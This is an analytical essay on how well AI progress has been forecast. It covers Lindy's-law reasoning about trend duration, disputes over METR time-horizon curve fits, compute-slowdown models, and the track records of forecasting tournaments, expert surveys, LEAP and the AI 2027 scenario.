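The same reasoning gives a formula for trends. Let t be the trend's current age and T the total time it will last.

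1. If today is a random moment in the trend's life, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + s).
3. A number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 has a probability of t/(t + s) of being at most t/(t + s).

So the chance of at least s more years is t/(t + s). For the second geyser, the chance of waiting at least another hour is 10/70, or 14%, so the chance of an eruption within the hour is 86%.

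Alexander counts seven years of rapid AI progress, from 2019 to 2026. The chance of at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance of an end within two years is 22%, the figure he gives. The chance of at least seven more years is 7/14, or 50%, so the median end date is 2033. The chance of at least ten more years is only 41%, so the formula does not justify extending the trend indefinitely.

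He also writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. Seven years is the median, but this distribution has no finite mean. Counting every trend that lasts more than another 70 years as lasting exactly 70 gives an average of 17 years. Raising the cap to 700 years gives 32, and every further tenfold increase adds about 16 more. Whether seven years is the median or the mean also affects the short-term forecast. A similar distribution with thinner tails has a mean of seven more years, but its median is only 2.9, and it gives a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years.

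### What the law assumes

The first assumption is that the forecaster is looking at a random moment in the trend's life. But people rarely ask how long a trend will last until it has gone on long enough to impress them. Suppose a trend is seven years old and nobody would have asked about it in its first three years. The random moment then falls between the end of the third year and the end of the trend, so only the most recent four years should count. This raises the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22% to 33%.

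The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing about how long such trends usually last. It would give a 90-year-old man an even chance of reaching 180. Alexander recommends it only for trends that the forecaster can't explain, and says that understanding the causes is better. AI forecasters are somewhere in between, since they know a good deal about the cost of data centres and very little about why scaling laws hold.

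The choice of start date affects the estimate even more. If the trend began with AlexNet in 2012, it is about 14 years old, and the chance that it ends within two years falls to 12.5%. If it began in 2024, when time horizons seem to have started growing faster, it is about two years old, and the chance rises to 50%.

Alexander's wording arguably favours the later date. He applies the law to the time before a trend "changes shape", measured from the last change, and a speed-up is a change of shape. On that reading, the current trend began in 2024. The 50% probability then covers a further acceleration as well as a slowdown, so it is little help in judging whether AI progress will soon stall. To estimate the chance of a stall, a forecaster has to define the trend's end as growth falling below a stated rate and measure the trend's age by the same definition.

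It isn't certain that a new trend began in 2024. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker of METR doubts that reinforcement learning caused a general change of pace that year. He suspects that METR's most informative tasks have come to resemble those that developers train on, because both must be easy to mark automatically. Some of the harder tasks may also suit AI unusually well, for example by letting it check its score any number of times. With only about 20 useful data points, luck could also explain part of the apparent change, although he notes that this becomes less plausible as more models come out.

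### Trends that continued and trends that stopped

Most of Alexander's examples are of people who predicted too early that a trend would bend. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, but the rates kept falling. South Korea's may have flattened in 2025, while Colombia's and Chile's were still falling. Year after year, the *World Energy Outlook* also forecast that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing at about the old rate.

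He chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often predictions of flattening fail. In Spain, growth did flatten. The economy grew by roughly 3.5% a year from the mid-1990s to 2007. Anyone who trusted that trend in 2009 and treated the recession as a blip would have expected growth of about 40% over the next ten years, but the economy grew by only about 10%.

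The record for airspeed supports both rules. Propellers improved along one S-curve and the jets that replaced them improved along another, so the record kept rising for about 70 years. Jets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h in 1976, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. The record has not been broken since then, though Lindy's law would have given the trend an even chance of lasting until about 2046. An engineer who knew the limits of the engines and an economist who knew what governments would pay for could have made a much better forecast.

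A series of S-curves can look like one long exponential, but only if each new technology arrives before the previous one has levelled off, and the graph does not guarantee that this will happen.

### The S-curve of February 2026

Haosen Ge and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania made this argument about AI in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a single S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, whereas METR had found one far in the future.

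Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams measured errors. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues squared the errors in minutes. Predicting double GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes adds 29 to their total, while missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by only 10% adds 190. The newest models therefore determined almost the whole curve, and their results happened to lie close to a straight line on an ordinary axis. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the different fitting methods made the comparison unfair.

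Ge and colleagues' second model treats an AI system's time horizon as the product of two parts, the ability of the underlying language model and a boost from reasoning, each with its own S-curve. The fit put the inflection point for the underlying models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. They argued that ordinary scaling had run its course, that reasoning had taken over in time to keep METR's trend line straight, and that progress would flatten without another breakthrough of the same size. On this view, extending the line assumes breakthroughs that have not happened yet, and they left others to judge how likely those were. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

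The single curve failed almost at once. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates for o3 and GPT-5, released shortly before and after June 2025, were 94 and 138 minutes, so a curve with its inflection point between them levels off at three to five hours. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 near the top of that range in December, but that model wasn't among the 15. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from an American think tank, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the day the paper appeared, and treats them as a refutation.

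METR published its estimates for those models two weeks after the paper. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.6, after a correction in March, was about 12 hours, well above the curve's ceiling. Part of the gap came from METR's new tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% (METR, 2026). The same adjustment would raise the curve's ceiling to at most about seven hours, which is within the interval for Opus 4.6 because that interval started at 5.3 hours.

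By May the graph had reached 16 hours. Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was at only 50% success and only for software. He is right that a horizon at 50% is a poor measure of reliability. But his objection doesn't support the S-curve, because he also notes that the graph for 80% success has the same general shape at a lower level.

The two-part model is harder to rule out. Its forecast stayed close to METR's long-run line until July 2026, so the models released in February couldn't test it. That line was at no more than about ten hours in July. The two-part model had reasoning already halfway up its S-curve and the underlying models well past their midpoint, so its forecast couldn't rise much above 20 hours. The best estimates for late 2026 are 30 hours or more, which is evidence against the model. But no measurement in that range is precise, and the claim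 that growth depends on new breakthroughs could be right even if the date of the inflection point was wrong. The version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still put the inflection point in the past and added a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

### If compute grows more slowly

Instead of looking for a bend in the graph, a forecaster can ask what has been driving the trend and whether it will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for compute. Their argument has three steps:

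1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which grows with both training compute and better methods.
2. Methods improve through experiments, and the number of experiments depends on compute.
3. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so each percentage point of growth in compute must have bought a fixed amount of growth in the horizon.

In symbols,

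growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective compute, and λ/β is the long-run percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more compute for experiments. A forecaster doesn't need to know these numbers separately, because past growth reveals their combined effect. At OpenAI, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. If compute had been doubling every seven months and slowed to every 14, the doubling time of the horizon would also go from about seven months to 14.

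There is good reason to expect such a slowdown, because companies have to commit money further ahead when they want to spend more. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can buy up to $1 billion worth of chips in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, the largest sites and their power plants take two to three, and a new $300 billion chip factory would take four to five.

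Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Their model puts the first one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

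The third step is the weak point, because any two quantities that grow exponentially keep a fixed ratio between their growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. The historical data would look the same if the number of researchers had been the real cause. Whitfill and colleagues therefore ran a separate check on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but use much the same methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, over a range of about four powers of ten in compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and test. But they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, the line flattened somewhat at the top, and they didn't consider the result decisive.

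Their model also assumes that only compute limits how fast methods improve, so adding a million AI researchers would make no difference. Becker, who helped develop the model, now calls that assumption perhaps too aggressive. Evidence from Anthropic suggests he is right to worry, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's recent acceleration.

Progress also depends on the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more of it. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so four times the labour raises the pace 2.1-fold, while four times as much of both raises it fourfold. After accounting for the added compute, he attributes less than 50% of the acceleration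 to AI, compared with METR's rough estimate of 80%. If he is right, a shortage of compute would slow progress even with plenty of AI researchers.

Becker's main reply to his own paper is that he now expects AI to reach remarkable capabilities before a compute slowdown has time to matter. METR's findings at Anthropic support him for the near future. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no significant bottleneck in methods, compute or data over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the study and it isn't confident.

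Whether the reply works depends on the current doubling time. At the recent pace of about four months, the horizon reaches a working month in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. At the long-run pace of seven months, it reaches a month in late 2028, when the slowdown may already have started. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, by a METR researcher, advises against extending the trend much beyond a one-month horizon, because automated research could speed it up and limits on compute could slow it down around 2030. The slowdown could still matter for tasks as long as a PhD, since the horizon would not reach that length until 2029 even at the recent pace.

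## The record of forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

Tournaments and surveys record forecasts before the outcomes are known, which avoids the hindsight that can bias backtests. Over the past ten years, professional forecasters, AI researchers and members of the public have made thousands of such predictions about AI. Their forecasts of benchmark scores were usually too low, while their forecasts of AI's wider effects were too high in some cases and too low in others.

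### A bad year and a good one

In mid-2021 Steinhardt's research group ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. It paid 60 to 70 people to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The first results came in a year later:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
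| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four questions were independent, two or more such misses would happen by chance about one time in 20. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% in 2022 extremely unlikely. They expected 52% in 2025, but Google's Minerva came within two points of that three years early.

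The forecasters had some excuses. They each earned only about $20 per question on average, and the website limited how wide a range they could enter. Google also published Minerva's score on the day the question closed, so the forecasts would have looked much better if it had published a day later. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which faced no such limits. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for the best MATH score in 2026.

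Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the contest's forecasters did. His forecasts of July 2022 were much better, but he made them just after the jump in scores. One year of better forecasts is weak evidence that he had found a better method.

### Which indicators ran ahead of the forecasts

Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of questions in 2019 from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into one. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each outcome fell within Metaculus's predicted range. He found no overall bias across the 69 questions, but Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value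 of technology companies, though that could be chance.

This fits the idea that AI does surprisingly well on tests while its practical effects lag behind. But Prieto had doubts because some of the other indicators had little to do with AI. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics chips. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions also closed before or very soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

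Metaculus forecasts about AI generally weren't very accurate. The site's log score is zero for a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the permitted range, and higher for one that puts more probability near the right answer. The AI questions averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of the AI questions scored below zero. Forecasts made about two years ahead did no worse than those made less than a year ahead. Forecasts that were too high tended to be much too high, with the outcome falling below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th.

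### Experts against superforecasters

Perhaps better forecasters would have done better. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this between June and October 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate change. The others were superforecasters, people who had already proved accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On four of them, the two groups gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

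| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it by much more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the two groups were still about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies, so a general suspicion of new technology can't explain their errors about AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove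 carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines actually captured. A more likely explanation for the superforecasters' errors about AI is that they had earned their reputation on questions where little usually changes.

The tournament also compared people with two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" algorithm, but not that it beat the trend algorithm. These results are good evidence for simple rules in general, but they don't support predicting no change in AI. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and benchmark scores fit neither description.

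Both groups also forecast far too little spending. They predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence in 2023. At Cotra's assumed 2025 price of $1 billion for 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $250 million. The largest runs have probably passed that size, so developers seem to have exceeded the forecast spending at least four years early. The experts started with higher figures but lowered them after discussion with the other participants, which made these forecasts worse.

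The next large group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so the outcome could reveal a clear difference in the groups' accuracy. The short-term results have done little to show whose long-term forecasts to believe, because accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of the risks by 2100.

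### The survey about 2025

A later survey recruited people who already expected fast progress. AI Digest, a website about AI, ran it with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

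Epoch AI compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, so two of the five benchmarks have very different starting points before and after the announcement:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score before o3 | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
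| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench uses a scale on which 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a reference solution by human experts. On the other four benchmarks, which are scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 percentage points. Predicting no change from the best scores after o3 would have missed by 30. The forecasts were far too low only on Cybench, but they were also clearly too low on OSWorld. On the log-odds scale, the OSWorld error was about as large as the error on SWE-Bench Verified, where the forecast was too high.

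These forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022, partly because many of the forecasters had seen o3's results. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the median FrontierMath forecast made before o3 was announced was below the 24% that o3 had scored by the end of 2024. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 413 of the forecasters, and 275 of them answered after the announcement, so the accurate forecast of 40% came mostly from people who had just seen the score rise from 2% to 24%.

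The forecasters did worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on numbers from August 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion by December. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion. The outdated starting figure therefore explains roughly half of the twofold miss, and underestimating growth explains the rest.

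They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. The survey asked what share of Americans would name computers or advances in technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, but the share rose only from about 0.4% to 0.6%. A forecast of no change would have been much closer.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. On the weapons question, many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent truly novel threats. They were right as far as Epoch AI knows, but OpenAI's definition of the higher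 rating also covered models that give meaningful help to someone with basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to give that help.

Forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030, the group's median date, forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it earlier. They could agree about the next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores mattered. The group's roughly correct benchmark forecasts therefore don't show that the world is on course for human-level AI in 2030, a conclusion the AI Futures Project describes as a naive reading.

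### LEAP's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025, a standing panel that surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public in monthly rounds. The experts include economists, computer scientists, policy specialists and employees of AI companies, and their median forecasts barely differed by profession. The public usually expected slower progress than the experts did.

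Most of LEAP's questions concern 2030 or later, but events have already overtaken several forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, who is on the panel himself, compares some of them with the results:

| Question | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Below Todd's own 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
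| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Well below Todd's own 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* noted that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a recent set of problems from LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, soon after one round of forecasts closed. Three quarters of the superforecasters had expected a score below 60% on the hard version of the test even in 2030.

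The size of the FrontierMath miss needs adjusting because the benchmark's owner fixed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If every one of those errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, the highest possible score before the fix would have been 58%, and a score of 40% on the old version would equal about 69% on the new one. In that extreme case, the fix would account for about half of the rise from 40% to 94%, but the panel's forecast would still have been far too low.

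Questions that can be scored early are also a biased sample. If someone forecasts 32% for the end of 2026, a score of 40% in 2025 immediately shows that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the deadline. The first results from a panel like LEAP will therefore make its members look more pessimistic than they were. The question about work avoids this problem because its deadline has passed, and that forecast was also too low.

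Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Experts also did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on total output and employment by now.

Some of LEAP's longer-range forecasts are easy to misread. In one question, panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers objected. The two differ because a panellist could be 90% sure that a scenario will lose the vote and still expect it to get 23% of the votes.

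### What AI researchers expected

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will reach various milestones. It ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The median is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. Fitting and combining the curves both require judgement, so the published median depends partly on the analysts.

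AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. It invited people at 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 answers remained. These figures and the medians below come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Median year for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Years away |
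|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The median forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved 12 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release. But when the 2024 survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the median was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they differ so much. Sarma and colleagues describe such wording effects as a known weakness of expert surveys, along with the risk that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to work in it. The 2024 sample is probably also biased in the other direction, because the leading companies now publish less at the conferences used to select participants, which made their staff less likely to be invited.

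Nobody can score those medians yet, but the surveys also asked about narrower milestones. Planned Obsolescence found the 2016 answers reasonably well calibrated, although language and programming advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. The 2022 answers were worse. The researchers expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or beat an expert at answering factual questions that anyone could look up, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

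### The mathematics of 2026

The researchers' largest known error concerns mathematics. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in a top journal and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems for which an American institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Todd reports that by December 2024 the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. That date had moved a few years later, while the date for human-level AI had moved earlier.

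In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although no model solved the sixth and hardest problem. A year later, according to Todd's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several systems solved all six. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In December 2024 the researchers' median forecast had been a wait of about 29 years, but the actual wait seems to have been less than two.

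Mathematicians quickly adopted the new tools. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledge AI's help rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

Other groups expected the breakthrough sooner than the researchers, but none of the medians came close:

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
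| AI researchers, 2023 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median wait of 27 years, or about 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Much the same | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus users, mid-2026 | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes the proof | 26.5% before 2030, median of December 2035 |

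The 60% comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and the 20% from a news item, AIGazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. The panel's experts disagreed widely on this question, with a quarter giving at least 81% for 2040 and another quarter 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had only 17 contributors and set the strictest conditions. Peer review of a long proof can take years, so their later date may partly reflect slow journals. A few years of review can't explain the researchers' error, since the gap between 2026 and 2054 is much longer. But a median doesn't show how much probability the researchers gave to earlier dates. If their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2026, for example, the result would be an ordinary surprise, while a 1% chance would make it a serious failure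 of calibration.

The experts surveyed in 2023 also got the order wrong. They expected a machine to wire a new house in 17 years and to solve a famous mathematics problem in 27. Moravec's paradox and the verifiability rule both predict the opposite order, because wiring needs skilled hands in an unfamiliar building, while a proof needs neither and can be checked by a computer. No machine has wired a new house yet.

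### Which rules the forecasters used

Among forecasters who explained their reasoning, those who extended a trend usually did better on benchmarks than those who judged how hard the test looked. The best evidence is the AI Digest survey, in which a few dozen people gave reasons for their answers. People who forecast RE-Bench scores between 0.9 and 1.2, a range that included the actual result of 1.13, tended to start from past rates of improvement. People with higher forecasts argued that companies would train heavily on such tasks, and some forecast scores above 1.82, the highest possible score implied by the survey's notes. Most people who forecast scores below 0.9 offered little more than a guess.

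On Cybench, by contrast, respondents often wrote that the test was hard instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest their models could carry out dangerous attacks. Both arguments led to low forecasts, and the actual score was 20 points above the median forecast. This explanation is Epoch AI's guess, based on one benchmark and the minority of respondents who gave reasons.

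Extending a trend can also go wrong near a benchmark's ceiling. Some forecasters expected scores on SWE-Bench Verified to soon reach the ceiling of around 90%, because scores rise quickly on the steep part of an S-curve, but the scores stopped at 80.9%. Flawed questions probably don't explain the shortfall, because the many models that Epoch AI tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

In 2021 forecasters had almost no trend to extend for MATH, only a few low scores from two generations of models. Its creators had found that scores rose very slowly with model size, but extending that trend would have wrongly predicted slow progress. A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on other benchmarks just after they appeared. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. MATH scores rose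 in almost exactly the same way, but the reader chose this example after seeing the results. A fair base rate would include every new benchmark, even those where scores did not rise.

Many respondents forecast revenue by assuming it would keep growing two- or threefold a year. This was the right kind of rule, but the rate was too low, as revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Todd describes a similar mistake in his own benchmark forecasts, which he often placed halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, according to Planned Obsolescence.

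Expecting little change worked for public opinion but failed for the use of AI at work. LEAP's typical forecast of use at work for the end of 2025 was 4%, almost the same as the 4.1% the panel started from, and the result was 5.7%. Both quantities rose by about 40%, but the forecasters expected a large change in opinion and no change in the use of AI at work.

On the Millennium Prize question, LEAP panellists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems with a team of mathematicians and might finish in a year to a year and a half. Panellists who gave low probabilities mostly did not mention this or dismissed it as corporate publicity. Hassabis was referring to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI produced an apparent solution to it about two months after the end of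 his range.

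## Graded scenarios, individual forecasts and correction for past error

Many forecasts of AI progress have turned out too slow, so an obvious remedy is to make a forecast in the usual way and then move it earlier. The popular advice is to add time to forecasts by the heads of AI companies, who have a reputation for naming dates that are too early. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too fast and most other groups too slow, which gives some support to both rules. He suggests that anyone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

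Both rules work only if a forecaster's next error resembles the last one. Several forecasters have graded their own predictions in enough detail to check this.

### The pace of AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far better than people at every kind of thinking, by the end of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. On quantitative measures, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

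In effect, each grade is a ratio of two times:

pace = time the scenario takes to reach a level / time the world takes to reach it

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the most valuable AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two and a half months later. OpenAI got there in October, after six months. The pace is 2.5/6, or 42%, close to the 44% that the scenario's authors mention in a discussion at Second Thoughts (2026). Other measures gave very different results:

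| Measure | Scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| 80% time horizon | Steepening curve | Close to the curve | 104%, or 66% against the graph first published |
| SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | Rise from 72% to 85% | 74.5% | About a fifth, counting in points |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Estimate | Estimate | 17% |

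The time horizon has two grades because the graph first published with the scenario contained an error. The 17% is also misleading. After a METR trial gave a much lower figure than they had assumed, the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. To take invented numbers, suppose the scenario has the speed-up rising from 30% to 60% during 2025, but it actually rose from 10% to 35%. The speed-up grew by 25 points instead of 30, which is nearly on schedule. But it ended only five points above the scenario's starting level, so the pace comes out at 5/30, or 17%.

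The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The AI Futures Project first grouped the predictions by subject, so that compute counted only once, and got 58% to 66%. Grouping is reasonable because the main uncertainty is what a given amount of compute can achieve, but without it the headline figure could have been almost 20 points higher.

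The authors convert the pace into dates by dividing the scenario's timelines by 0.65. The scenario has coding automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives 32 months, which moves that date to December 2027. Superintelligence moves to mid-2029. Because the authors also expect growth in compute and staff to slow, they put the automation of coding at mid-2028 and superintelligence at mid-2030.

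In July the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as the central figure, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The pace is an average since April 2025, so a rise from 65% to 75% would mean that the first half of 2026 ran at about 90%. But the two grades aren't fully comparable, because the update leaves out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the slow SWE-Bench result, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Part of the improvement is real, though, since company valuations had caught up with the scenario by the spring and revenue overtook it. According to Todd, the largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

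Some predictions were wrong in ways that a measure of pace doesn't capture. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, but nothing like that seems to have happened. The scenario also gives the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, when the real lead was two months at most. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of public concern about AI, which barely changed in the survey the authors had chosen.

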